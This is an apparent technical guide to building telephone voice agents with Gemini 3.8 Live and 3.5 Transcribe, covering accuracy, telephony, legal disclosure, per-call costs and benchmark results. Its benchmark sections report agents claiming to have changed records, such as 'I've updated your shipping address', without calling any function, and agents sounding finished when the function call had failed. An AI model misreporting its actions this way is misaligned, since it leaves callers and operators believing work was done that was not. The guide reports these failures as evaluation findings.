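
Developers can fill these gaps with a small test of their own. A hospital could take 100 real calls, with the patients' permission, and have someone transcribe them by hand. It should count the model's errors in names, dates and drugs separately, as Omi Health's *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* does for drugs, and compare error rates by accent and line quality. It should also look closely at the worst calls. In the swyxbench study, the five models differed from the reference on 9% to 12% of the words overall,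 but on at least 13% to 18% in the worst one in 20 talks.

### When to use it in a voice agent

Gemini 3.8 Live can transcribe both sides of a conversation without a second model. Its transcripts are usually good enough for captions, a searchable call log, or a rough record for a supervisor. The Live model responds to the audio rather than the transcript, so it can respond correctly even when the transcript contains an error. For example, it might transcribe "Thursday" as "Tuesday" but still book the appointment for Thursday.

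The live version of 3.5 Transcribe makes sense in a cascade, where the text model depends on the transcript, especially if the calls contain many unusual names. Google lists custom vocabulary as a feature of live transcription but not of live agents. A team that already runs a cascade can replace its current recognizer with Google's model and compare the two on the same calls, though it must handle the 10-minute limit.

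Many companies will want both a natural conversation and an accurate record. They can run the call on 3.8 Live, save the audio, and send the file to the version of 3.5 Transcribe for recordings after the caller hangs up. This adds no delay to the conversation, and it provides the speaker labels and word timestamps that live transcription lacks. They have to pay for a second model and store the recordings safely, so they may prefer to do this only for calls that end in a payment, a complaint or a medical decision.

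## The applications Google has in mind

Some of the applications Google names in its posts and documentation for these models hold a conversation and need a Live model. The others only need text and can use 3.5 Transcribe.

| Application | Model | What it depends on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent that completes tasks | 3.8 Live, or Extended Thinking for harder cases | function calls during the conversation | an interruption can cancel a call |
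| Agent that sees through a camera | 3.8 Live | images sent alongside the audio | one image a second |
| Multilingual agent | 3.8 Live | automatic language detection | no setting that fixes the language |
| Live captions | 3.5 Transcribe, live | interim text | no speaker labels |
| Dictation | 3.5 Transcribe, live | smart mode | may drop words the speaker wanted to keep |
| Analysis of recorded calls | 3.5 Transcribe, for recordings | speaker labels and word timestamps | experimental with three or more speakers |

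Companies analyzing calls may also be unable to combine custom vocabulary with speaker labels. Google's model page for the Gemini API lists custom vocabulary as incompatible with speaker labels and timestamps, but Google Cloud's sample code for the Agent Platform uses vocabulary and speaker labels together. A company that wants its product names spelled correctly and its speakers labeled should test that combination early.

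Google Cloud also lists uses by industry, including shopping assistants, game characters, tutors, and voice control for robots, smart glasses and vehicles. A newer entry is the "branded corporate ambassador", an on-screen avatar based on an employee or a paid performer who has signed a release. Two other entries have become more cautious since Google Cloud's March version of the list:

| Industry | March 2026 | November 2026 |
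|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | health companions for patient support and education | guides to facilities and care logistics |
| Financial services | advisers on wealth management and investment | agents that triage everyday banking requests |

Google Cloud doesn't explain the change, but both entries now describe logistics instead of advice. By that standard, an insurer's voice agent is better suited to booking an inspection than to telling a caller whether the company will pay.

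### What customers and Google have built

There is little public evidence from customers. Google says Vivo, Intellitek Health and Lingopal gave positive feedback on the speed, accuracy and language range of 3.5 Transcribe, but it doesn't describe what they built. Google Cloud gives a little more detail about Lumeris, a healthcare company that moved its patient assistant, Tom, to the Live API. Lumeris called the result "more responsive and personalized", but it was using a model older than the 3.8 generation.

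The thorwebdev account on DEV lists demonstrations from earlier this year, including an agent on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a multi-speaker game by Fishjam and a talking version of Reachy Mini, a small robot. These also predate 3.8 Live, and they show the range of devices developers can connect but not how often an agent finishes a customer's task.

Google's own products are the best examples of dictation. On Android, a keyboard feature called Rambler uses 3.5 Transcribe to turn rambling speech into tidy text and lets people edit it by voice. In Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the model can use the screen and chat history, with permission, to get file names right. In the Gemini app on macOS, it can also call other Gemini models to summarize a file or generate an image. As of August, Google offered this function calling only in the macOS app, so developers who wanted it had to pass the transcript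 to another model themselves.

### Connecting an insurer's telephone line

Suppose a home insurer wants an agent for customers who have already reported damage. A caller with a flooded kitchen gives a claim number, asks whether the policy covers a hotel, and books an inspection. To take such calls, the insurer first has to connect the Live API to the telephone network.

Schaeff, in *Add Telephony to a Gemini Live Agent with Twilio*, shows how to do this with Twilio, a company that links phone numbers to software. The April tutorial uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, but 3.8 Live takes the same audio formats:

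1. The customer dials the insurer's number, and Twilio asks the insurer's server what to do.
2. The server tells Twilio to play a short message and then open an audio stream over a WebSocket.
3. Twilio sends the caller's speech as 8 kHz audio in μ-law, a telephone format that uses one byte per sample. The server converts it to 16-bit PCM at 16 kHz and passes it to Google.
4. The server converts the model's reply from 24 kHz PCM to 8 kHz μ-law and returns it to Twilio in frames of 160 bytes, each lasting 20 ms.

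The insurer's API key stays on its server, so this design doesn't need ephemeral tokens. When the caller interrupts, the server has to clear its own queue and send Twilio a `clear` message, because Twilio keeps a separate queue. The server must also prompt the model to greet the caller, because otherwise each side waits for the other to speak.

Converting the reply from 24 to 8 kHz can cause distortion because 8 kHz audio can't represent sounds above 4 kHz. Schaeff converts it in two steps, first to 16 kHz and then to 8 kHz, to reduce the distortion, but an audio library that filters out those sounds before the conversion is a safer choice. Schaeff's tutorial also depends on `audioop`, which Python removed in version 3.13.

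The phone line cuts off sound above 4 kHz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies, and converting the caller's audio to a 16 kHz sample rate doesn't restore it. A claim number containing letters is therefore harder to recognize by phone than through an app, so the agent should read every claim number back.

### The claim call

3.8 Live suits this line better than Extended Thinking because the agent mostly looks things up, and because the booking needs a blocking call.

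The agent needs five functions:

| Function | When the model may call it | Type | What the insurer's software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_claim` | the caller has confirmed the number | asynchronous | the claim exists and the caller's details match |
| `get_cover` | the caller asks what the policy covers | asynchronous | the identity check succeeded |
| `get_slots` | the caller wants an inspection | asynchronous | an inspector covers that address |
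| `book_inspection` | the caller has agreed to a specific date, time and address | blocking | the slot is still free and the application offered it on this call |
| `transfer_to_person` | the caller asks, or the agent can't resolve the problem | blocking | an employee is available |

Google's *Live API best practices* recommends writing such conditions into each function's description. Its sample appointment tool allows a booking only after the client has heard the available times and explicitly confirmed one. Google also recommends starting the system instructions with the persona, followed by conversational rules and then guardrails, and separating one-time steps from topics the caller may return to. Here, collecting the claim number is a one-time step, while questions about cover can come up at any point.

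The insurer shouldn't copy all of Google's sample prompt, which is for a career coach and includes two instructions not to repeat what the client says. Those instructions would prevent the agent from reading the claim number back. The insurer's instructions should require the agent to say the number one character at a time, with a word for each letter ("S for sugar"), and to wait for the caller to say yes before it calls `find_claim`.

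The insurer can also add a check digit, a final digit calculated from the others, so that software can reject most misheard numbers before searching for them. But a correct claim number doesn't prove who is calling, because it may be printed on a letter that other people have seen. The agent should also ask for something else, such as a date of birth, and reveal nothing about the claim until the software has checked the answer.

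The caller then asks about the hotel. `get_cover` returns the relevant clause from this customer's policy, and the agent explains it, including any limit on cost or number of nights. The agent shouldn't answer from the model's general knowledge, since policies differ. It also shouldn't promise payment on a claim that the insurer hasn't decided. If the clause doesn't answer the question, the agent should offer a transfer.

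For the inspection, the agent offers two or three appointment slots and repeats the chosen date, time and address. It calls `book_inspection` only after the caller agrees. The model could still mistake a hesitant "yeah, maybe" for agreement, and the insurer's software can't detect that by checking the slot. For anything that costs the caller money, such as accepting a settlement, the insurer could require a key press on the phone, which ordinary code can verify.

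Schaeff suggests using Twilio's `<Dial>` instruction for transfers but leaves developers to build that part. The application should give the employee the claim number, a summary of the call and the status of any booking, so that the caller doesn't have to start again. It should then close the Live session, because the model no longer needs the audio. The server should also use `<Dial>` if it loses its connection to Google and can't resume the session. If nobody is available, the application can arrange a callback.

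Apps that call users back need a protected server address for outbound calls. In the tutorial, anyone who finds this address can place calls at the developer's expense, and Schaeff warns developers to secure it before going live.

3.8 Live can book a caller's inspection in Polish, but the employee who takes over may speak only English. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate could interpret, with some risk of error. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that language detection can struggle with non-native accents and rapid switching, and that the translated voice may change after a long pause. A bilingual employee is a better choice when the claim is in dispute.

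### The watermark and the model cards

Google said in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, its March launch post for the previous model, that it marks all of the model's audio with SynthID, a watermark that people can't hear but software can detect. If someone circulated a recording of the insurer's agent, a detector could help show that the voice was AI-generated.

Callers can't hear the watermark, so it doesn't help them during the conversation. Converting the speech to telephone audio discards much of the original signal, so the insurer should test detection on recordings from a real phone line before relying on it. The insurer should also confirm that Google applies the watermark to 3.8 Live, since the March statement covers only the earlier model.

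A model card is Google's summary of what a model is for, how the company tested it and where it falls short. In the card for the 3.5 audio models, Google recommends 3.5 Transcribe for transcription, "agentic voice features" and low-latency conversational agents. It also warns of occasional slowness, timeouts and hallucinations. Because a hallucination can put words in a transcript that nobody said, the insurer should keep the audio of any call that could lead to a dispute.

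Google DeepMind also reports that the 3.5 audio models are unlikely to reach the capability levels it associates with severe harm. It bases this partly on tests of two more capable Gemini models. The assessment covers dangerous abilities, so it doesn't show that an agent will explain an insurance policy correctly.

Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the known limitations of 3.8 Live's predecessor, although Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card for the 3.8 audio models, updated on 24 September. The insurer should read that card before launch, but no model card can cover the insurer's own functions, policies and phone line.

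### Telling callers about the AI and the recording

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That exception would be hard to claim for a natural-sounding voice on the phone. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. An insurer that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is probably a provider under the Act, so it shouldn't rely on Google to meet this duty.

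Under EU data protection law, the insurer needs a legal basis for recording calls and must tell callers why it records them, how long it keeps the audio and what kinds of companies receive it. Here, those companies include Google and Twilio. Consent is one possible basis, but national law can be stricter. In Germany, for example, secretly recording a private conversation can be a crime.

No general US federal law requires a company to tell callers they are speaking to an AI, and state laws vary. Utah requires businesses to tell customers who clearly ask. Federal wiretapping law generally allows recording if one party to the call consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential calls. Since the insurer can't tell from a mobile number which state the caller is in, it should follow the stricter rule on every call.

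Callbacks fall under a different US law. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before an AI agent calls them. The insurer can ask for that consent when it arranges the callback, or have an employee make the call.

Twilio's opening message is a good place for the disclosure. In Schaeff's tutorial, the message is only "Connecting to Gemini Live". The insurer could replace this with "You're speaking to an AI assistant, and we record this call. You can ask for a person at any time." Twilio plays this fixed text before it opens the audio stream, so the model can't omit or rephrase it, and callers hear it before any of their speech reaches Google. A caller who doesn't want to be recorded needs another option, such as an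 unrecorded line, where the insurer should also turn off transcripts.

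## What a voice agent costs to run

Google advertises per-minute prices for its Live models but bills by the token. The Bubble's *Developers can create real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026), a news item that rewords Google's launch post, gives $0.005 per minute of audio input and $0.018 per minute of audio output. Google's pricing page listed the same rates on 11 October, and they apply to 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking and the older 3.1 Flash Live.

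Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio, or 1,500 per minute. At $3.00 per million tokens, a minute of input costs $0.0045, which Google rounds up to $0.005. At $12.00 per million, a minute of output costs $0.018.

| Model | Audio input, per million tokens | Audio input, per minute | Output, per million tokens | Output, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live, 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and 3.1 Flash Live | $3.00 | $0.005 | $12.00 (audio) | $0.018 |
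| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, live | $3.50 | $0.005 | $21.00 (text) | $0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, recordings | $2.00 | $0.003 | $12.00 (text) | $0.002 |

For transcription, Google assumes a minute of speech produces 175 tokens of text. Input and output together cost about $0.009 a minute for live audio and $0.005 for recordings, so transcribing a recorded six-minute call costs about 3 cents. The Live models' rates for content other than audio are $0.75 per million tokens for text input, $1.00 for images and $4.50 for text output.

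### A six-minute call at the advertised rates

Suppose a customer spends six minutes on a call to the home insurer about a flooded kitchen. The application streams the caller's audio throughout, and the agent speaks for two minutes in total. At the advertised rates, the call costs 6 × $0.005 + 2 × $0.018 = $0.066, or $0.063 without the rounding. Ten thousand such calls would cost about $660.

Google says in its guide to best practices that it charges on every turn for all the tokens in the session's context window, including those from earlier turns. A turn is one user input and the model's response. An estimate that counts each second of audio only once is therefore too low for a session with more than one turn.

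In the Google developer forum thread *Pricing of Speech to Speech live model*, Google's Fortin told Damian that the Live API has no flat price per minute. The model keeps the original audio of earlier turns to preserve tone, and Google charges for that audio again at the normal input rate. Ten seconds of conversation therefore costs much more at the end of a long call than at the start.

A developer's bills support this. In *Does Gemini Live native-audio bill cumulative prompt tokens on every turn?*, Surajkumar_Salimath recalculated the cost of a set of calls from their token counts. Adding up the counts for every turn gave a figure within about 3% of the actual bill, while using only the last count gave a figure 8.6 times too low.

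Google probably charges for silence too. Its June guide says that when proactive audio is on, Google bills input for the entire time the model is listening. The guide predates 3.8 Live, but that model always has proactive audio on in the Gemini API. If the same rule applies, the insurer would pay for all six minutes of input, including the two when the agent is speaking.

### The same call under the billing rules

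The cost now depends on the number of turns. If the call has 12 turns, one every 30 seconds, each turn adds 750 tokens of input and 250 tokens of the agent's speech to the history. Google charges for 750 input tokens on the first turn, 1,750 on the second and 11,750 on the last. The total for the call is 75,000 input tokens, of which only 9,000 are new and the rest are history from earlier turns.

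The model's input also includes its instructions, the descriptions of its functions and the results those functions return. The table assumes that this text totals 2,500 tokens on each turn. It includes the cost of transcripts of both sides, which Google bills at the text output rate. The caller and the agent speak for five minutes in total.

| Item | Tokens billed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's audio, first time | 9,000 | $0.027 |
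| Agent's speech | 3,000 | $0.036 |
| Earlier audio, charged again | 66,000 | $0.198 |
| Instructions, functions and results | 30,000 | $0.023 |
| Transcripts | 875 | $0.004 |
| Total | | $0.29 |

That cost is more than four times the estimate based on advertised rates, and over two thirds of it is for audio that Google has already billed. The last turn costs about 4 cents, compared with less than 1 cent for the first.

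The total could be lower if the server drops silence from the history, but Google's documentation is unclear on whether 3.8 Live does this. If the history holds only the agent's two minutes of speech and three minutes from the caller, the call costs about 21 cents. Digital Matters, using its own assumptions, estimates about 17 cents for a five-minute call and about 57 cents for a ten-minute call. A simple curve through those two figures gives 23 cents for six minutes, so a budget of 21 to 29 cents seems reasonable for 12 turns.

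The total for the same six minutes rises to about 45 cents with 20 turns and falls to 17 cents with 6. Twenty turns isn't extreme, since Surajkumar_Salimath's calls of 5.6 and 5.8 minutes had 20 and 22. The 5.8-minute call cost about 37% less than the other despite having more turns, which the mix of audio and cheaper text may explain. You therefore can't predict a bill from turn count alone.

It is also unclear whether a function call triggers a new charge for the conversation history. Google's definition of a turn suggests that a lookup in the middle of one doesn't, but if it does, the four function calls in the insurer's conversation would add about 7.5 cents. The insurer can check this by adding up the token counts for some test conversations and comparing them with the bill.

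### Keeping the history short

A six-minute call is too short to trigger context window compression, which discards old turns and should limit the repeated charges on longer calls. It produces only 12,000 tokens of audio, below both the 25,000-token threshold in Google's cost-saving example and the higher default.

Lowering the compression threshold may not shrink the audio history. Damian tested several thresholds on 3.1 Flash Live and found that compression shortened text as expected but not audio. With a threshold of 6,000 tokens and a target of 2,500, the audio history grew to about 8,200 tokens and never shrank. These tests don't show whether 3.8 Live has the same problem, so the insurer should check that the token count drops before relying on compression to save money.

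Damian's team instead closes the session at around 6,000 tokens, summarizes the conversation in text and opens a new session. The insurer's call would reach 6,000 tokens about halfway through. Restarting the session once would reduce the cost from 29 cents to about 18, plus a little for the summary. Session resumption wouldn't reduce the cost because it restores the full history.

A restart loses the caller's earlier tone of voice, and a careless summary could omit the claim number. Saving 11 cents hardly justifies that risk on a six-minute call, though a restart is probably worthwhile on a twenty-minute one. The insurer shouldn't save money by removing confirmations. Reading back an appointment late in the call might add a 4-cent turn, much less than the cost of sending an inspector to the wrong address.

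### Reasoning, video and search

Extended Thinking has the same rates as 3.8 Live, and Google's output price includes thinking tokens. Google doesn't state on its pricing page whether it bills reasoning as text or audio. AI Founders' *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (2026), a Czech commentary on the successor model, reports that Google bills that model's reasoning as text output, at $4.50 per million tokens. If Extended Thinking works the same way, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add about 2 cents to the call, compared with 6 cents at the audio rate.

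Hard questions can cost far more. AI Founders cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of $4.15 an hour for Gemini 4 Live at its "high" setting on a reasoning-heavy workload. The audio rates alone come to $1.38 an hour. AI Founders attributes the gap to reasoning, but some of it could come from repeated charges for earlier audio.

Video costs are hard to estimate because Google's figures differ. The pricing page lists $0.002 a minute, which implies about 2,000 tokens a minute at the image rate. Google's older figure of 258 tokens per second would make it $0.015 a minute. If the caller shows the flooded kitchen for two minutes, the images cost between 0.4 and 3.1 cents the first time, and Google may charge for them again on every later turn.

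In *Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, a forum thread about an older model, a developer streaming one image a second saw about 1 million tokens an hour on the AI Studio dashboard but about 9 million on the bill. For 3.1 Flash Live, Google suggests sending images only while someone is speaking, to avoid extra costs. The insurer could go further and ask for a few still pictures instead of video, since those are enough to show a puddle.

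Google Search is free for the first 5,000 queries a month, shared across all Gemini 3 and newer models. After that, each costs 1.4 cents, and one request can trigger several queries. The insurer can leave search off, since its agent answers from the customer's policy.

The phone line and the server are separate expenses, and the estimate from Digital Matters also leaves out carrier charges. If the line and server together cost the insurer a cent a minute, they add 6 cents to this call. Unlike Google's charges, these expenses usually depend on the length of the call, not on how often the speakers take turns.

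### Is it cheaper than a cascade?

The Bubble's version of Google's post calls the new models "a more efficient alternative to layered architectures", meaning cascades. "Efficient" could mean faster or cheaper, but the new models are cheaper than cascades only for short calls.

The main reason is that the speech-to-speech model processes the earlier conversation as audio on each turn, while a cascade sends it to its text model as text. One minute of speech makes about 1,500 tokens of audio or 175 tokens of text. Google also charges four times as much for an audio token on 3.8 Live as for an input token on the text model Gemini 3.8 Flash. Keeping that minute in the history therefore costs about 34 times as much per turn with 3.8 Live as with 3.8 Flash.

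For the insurer's call, the live version of 3.5 Transcribe costs about 5.4 cents. If the text model runs once for each of the 12 replies and four function calls, using 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens each time, 3.8 Flash adds 4.8 cents at current rates. If the synthesizer costs as much per minute as 3.8 Live's speech, the agent's two minutes of speech add 3.6 cents. The total is about 14 cents, roughly half the higher estimate for 3.8 Live. The cascade would still be cheaper if the synthesizer cost twice as much.

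This advantage will shrink when the introductory price of 3.8 Flash ends. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, the model costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until 31 December. Both prices double on 1 January 2027, as they do on the Gemini API, and the same cascade will then cost about 19 cents. A developer could keep the total near 11 cents by using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but would have to check that it handles the insurer's functions reliably.

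A two-minute call with four turns and one lookup costs about 5 cents at current prices with either 3.8 Live or the cascade. 3.8 Live is slightly cheaper for shorter calls, such as a customer asking when a parcel will arrive. The cascade is cheaper for longer calls, and the gap widens quickly with call length.

But a cascade takes more work to build and maintain. If the insurer saves 15 cents a call on 10,000 calls a month, it saves $1,500, which may not cover the extra engineering. At a million calls a month, it would save $150,000, easily enough to pay for a dedicated team.

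### Other speech-to-speech models

Staying on 3.1 Flash Live offers no clear saving if the stream is open throughout, as in the insurer's call, because its rates are the same. But Google says it charges for audio on that model only while the application is sending it, so an application that stops the stream whenever the caller is silent could bring the six-minute call down to about 20 cents. It would need its own speech detector to catch interruptions.

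AI Founders quotes OpenAI prices that the technology site VentureBeat published in December. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.055 to $0.07 a minute, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 costs $0.066 to $0.11. ElevenLabs charges about $0.08 a minute for its basic real-time service. The table shows these prices multiplied by six, next to the estimates for Google's models.

| Option | Six-minute call, 12 turns |
|---|---|
| Cascade with 3.5 Transcribe and 3.8 Flash | $0.14, rising to $0.19 in January |
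| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, stream paused in silence | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.21 to $0.29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | $0.21 to $0.29, plus reasoning |
| GPT-Live-1 | $0.33 to $0.42 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | $0.40 to $0.66 |
| ElevenLabs Realtime | $0.48 |

Google calls its prices competitive, which is fair for this call because 3.8 Live costs less than either OpenAI model. But the difference is much smaller than the one between the advertised rates. VentureBeat's figure for Gemini, $0.023 a minute, is the price of a minute of input plus a minute of output, so it leaves out the repeated charges. It isn't clear whether the OpenAI figures include similar charges.

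If they do, OpenAI's model could be cheaper for long calls. With two turns a minute and the full history kept, the average cost of 3.8 Live reaches $0.055 a minute after about seven minutes and $0.07 after about ten. An insurer with many long calls should restart long Gemini sessions and then compare actual bills.

Reasoning can remove Google's price advantage even sooner. At $4.15 an hour, six minutes of Gemini 4 Live on its "high" setting would cost about 42 cents, the same as the upper figure for GPT-Live-1.

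AI Founders recommends comparing the cost per resolved call instead of the cost per minute. If the insurer's agent costs 29 cents a call but resolves half its calls, each resolved call costs 58 cents in AI charges, and the insurer still pays employees to handle the rest. A model that costs 40 cents a call and resolves four calls in five would be cheaper, at 50 cents per resolved call.

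## How well the models perform as voice agents

Google launched the two 3.8 Live models with results from six benchmarks, or standard tests. Wheatley reported them on release day:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Model | Launch result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Speech to Speech Index | average of four scores | Extended Thinking | 82.6 |
| Big Bench Audio | answers to spoken reasoning questions | Extended Thinking | 97.7% |
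| τ-Voice | customer-service tasks with a simulated caller | Extended Thinking | 68.6% |
| τ-Voice-banking | similar tasks at a bank with hundreds of policy documents | Extended Thinking | 35.1% |
| Speech Agent Arena | which model human callers prefer | 3.8 Live | 2nd |
| EVA-Bench | accuracy and quality of calls with a simulated caller | 3.8 Live | 1st |

Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a Chinese edition of the firm's leaderboard from before the release of Gemini 4 Live, supports most of these figures. It gives the same index, Big Bench Audio and τ-Voice scores and ranks 3.8 Live second in the Arena. It lists Extended Thinking at its "high" thinking level, so developers who choose "low" may get different results. The banking score matches passing 34 of the test's 97 tasks. Wheatley gives only the rank for EVA-Bench, so it is unclear how close the other models were.

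### Spoken reasoning questions

Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 questions recorded in synthetic voices, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The model receives a question as audio and answers aloud, and an AI judge compares the answer with the official one. For example, the model has to count the pieces of fruit in a list of what someone has, or work out whether a set of walking directions leads back to the start.

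Extended Thinking got 23 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and 3.8 Live got 83 wrong. Each question contains everything the model needs to answer it, and nobody interrupts the model. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so a model could get about half of those right by guessing. Several models now score above 99%, so the test is less useful for choosing between the best ones.

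### A customer-service call in τ-Voice

τ-Voice (τ is the Greek letter tau) tests whether an agent can finish a job over the phone. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, describe 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

GPT-4.1, a text model, simulates the customer by writing each line from a set of instructions. A synthesizer then speaks it in one of several voices, some with strong accents, and software adds street noise, phone-line compression and short dropouts. Every two seconds, a model determines whether the customer should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". The agent being tested has a policy document and functions for looking up and changing records.

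The paper describes a three-minute call to an older Gemini Live model, in which a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Eight seconds in, the agent interrupts with "Hello!" while the customer is still explaining that there are two problems. About a minute later, the agent asks which one to deal with first. The customer interrupts to choose the jigsaw, and the agent stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds, until the customer speaks again.

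While the agent is confirming the exchange, the customer says "give me a moment" to somebody else. The agent wrongly replies, "Sure, take your time." It then reads out an order number, which the customer confirms, and offers some 500-piece puzzles. This time it correctly keeps talking when the customer says "mm-hmm". To complete the task, it has to record the exchange the customer chooses and change the address.

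After a call, a program compares the company's database with the correct end state. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain things. A call passes if both changes are in the database, even if the conversation was clumsy. It fails if the old address is still there, even if the agent was pleasant and told the customer that the address had been changed.

In the paper, the older Gemini model completed 26% of tasks under these conditions and 31% with clear audio and no interruptions. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself and averages up to three attempts at each task. Extended Thinking's 68.6% is a large improvement on the older model's result, but 3.8 Live scored only 30.1%, below Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's 37.7% at its high thinking level.

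Scores from different testers aren't interchangeable. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a company article about the benchmark, gives 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 52.1% for the same model. Developers should compare Extended Thinking's score only with other scores from Artificial Analysis.

### Voice compared with text

Sierra tests text agents on the same 278 tasks, with the same functions and scoring, so comparing the results gives an estimate of how much ability a model loses on the phone. The best text models in its article, including Gemini 3 Pro, complete about 85% of the tasks. Extended Thinking scores about 16 points lower. 3.8 Live scores well below the 54% of GPT-4.1, a text model without a reasoning stage.

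Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, because Gemini 3 Pro isn't a text version of Extended Thinking. Princeton's *Provider*, a results page for Google's models, lists text scores of 82.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a cleaned-up set of airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on that set and 52.8% on the original, so faults in the tasks can affect a score as much as the switch to voice does.

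On this evidence, Google's best text models are still more reliable than its 3.8 Live models at customer-service tasks. That supports having a live agent pass hard cases to a text model through a function call, although τ-Voice doesn't test this.

### Why the banking score is so low

In the banking test, the agent works for a fictional bank and can search its 698 policy documents by keyword or by meaning, or browse them with text commands. The agent gets one attempt at each of the 97 tasks, and success on all but nine again depends on the final state of the database.

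Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* gives the example of a customer who disputes a card payment. The agent has to find the right dispute policy, work out whether the customer should get a temporary credit, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue the credit, all in the correct order. The documents mention some of the functions it needs, but it doesn't get a complete list at the start.

Doing well on single questions doesn't guarantee success in a chain of steps like this. If the steps were independent, an agent that got each of ten steps right 97.7% of the time would complete 79% of its tasks. At 90% per step, it would complete 35%, about what Extended Thinking achieved. Real tasks vary in length and their steps aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly modest error rates add up. Choosing the right policy from hundreds of documents is also harder than answering a single question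 about counting fruit.

The banking tasks are difficult mainly for reasons other than speech. When Sierra introduced them, the best text model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, completed about 25%, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Extended Thinking scored above that 25% over the phone, but it is a newer model, and newer text models have probably improved too.

The 35.1% is uncertain because it comes from one attempt at each of only 97 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 45%. Even at the top of that range, more than half the calls end with the wrong records.

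A bank therefore shouldn't let Extended Thinking handle such requests unattended. The score doesn't distinguish between an agent that gives up and one that freezes the wrong card, which does much more harm. Without a check, the bank may not learn of the mistake until the customer complains. An employee should approve any change to the account, as with the refund in the billing dispute. The same applies to an insurer's disputed claims, which also depend on long sets of rules.

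### What goes wrong in failed calls

Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed τ-Voice calls, made with older models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agent made the first critical error in 77 of them, and the simulated customer made it in the other 14.

| First critical error by the agent | Calls |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 29 |
| Misheard speech | 26 |
| Made-up information or actions | 12 |
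| No response | 5 |
| Ran out of time | 5 |

Identity checks were the biggest obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then couldn't open the account. Other agents completed one part of a request but not the rest. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any function call, so the caller would have believed the address had been changed.

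Adding interruptions and murmurs to the shop tasks lowered the older Gemini model's score from 45% to 33%, while adding accents lowered it by only one point. The accents were synthesized, so the model may do worse with real callers.

Google has since improved how its models handle turn-taking in conversation. Artificial Analysis tests this with recordings in which a speaker pauses, finishes, interrupts or says "mm-hmm". On its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, 3.8 Live scores 96.1% and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking 91.9%, compared with 72% to 74% for 3.1 Flash Live.

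Google DeepMind also says its live models handle phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses "reliably and accurately". Developers should look for results on τ-Entity, a newer test from the same family, before relying on this claim. In τ-Entity, the agent calls a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a code or a medication. The agent passes a task only if it gets the value exactly right in three separate calls, including one with heavy line noise and one with distorted speech.

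Complaints from individual developers are weaker evidence than these tests. The reports of duplicate calendar events and of an agent that spoke twice after a function call each came from one developer using a Gemini 2.5 model. A team can use these reports to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often 3.8 Live has the same faults.

### Calls with human participants

The Speech Agent Arena uses people instead of simulated callers. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) explains that paid participants carry out the same scenario with two unnamed models and then choose the one they prefer. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the agent must use functions, for example to book a dental check-up or order two pizzas within a budget. In the other 20, it only answers questions, such as when a pool opens.

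The firm converts the choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. The larger the gap between two models' scores, the more likely the higher-rated one is to be chosen. The firm also measures task success, the share of conversations in which the model made the correct final function call. AI judges exclude conversations in which the participant departed from the task, then use the transcript and the record of calls to decide whether the model succeeded.

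3.8 Live placed second, 15 points behind 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal thinking level. With that gap, callers would choose the older model about 52% of the time. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave margins of error of nearly 30 points either way for most models, so the two are effectively tied.

On the leaderboard in early December, 3.8 Live completes 94.6% of its tasks and 3.1 Flash Live completes 74.1%. When the Arena opened, Artificial Analysis noted that in some calls the agent sounded as though it had done the job when the necessary function call had failed. A company that judged 3.1 Flash Live only by how much people liked talking to it would have missed its lower task success.

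3.8 Live also beats Extended Thinking here, which reverses the τ-Voice result:

| | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking, high |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| τ-Voice 1.0 | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| Arena task success | 94.6% | 86.0% |
| Arena Elo | 1,063 | 927 |

The Elo gap implies that callers would prefer 3.8 Live about 69% of the time. The difference in task success is probably real too, because in August two competing models with almost the same scores as these had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

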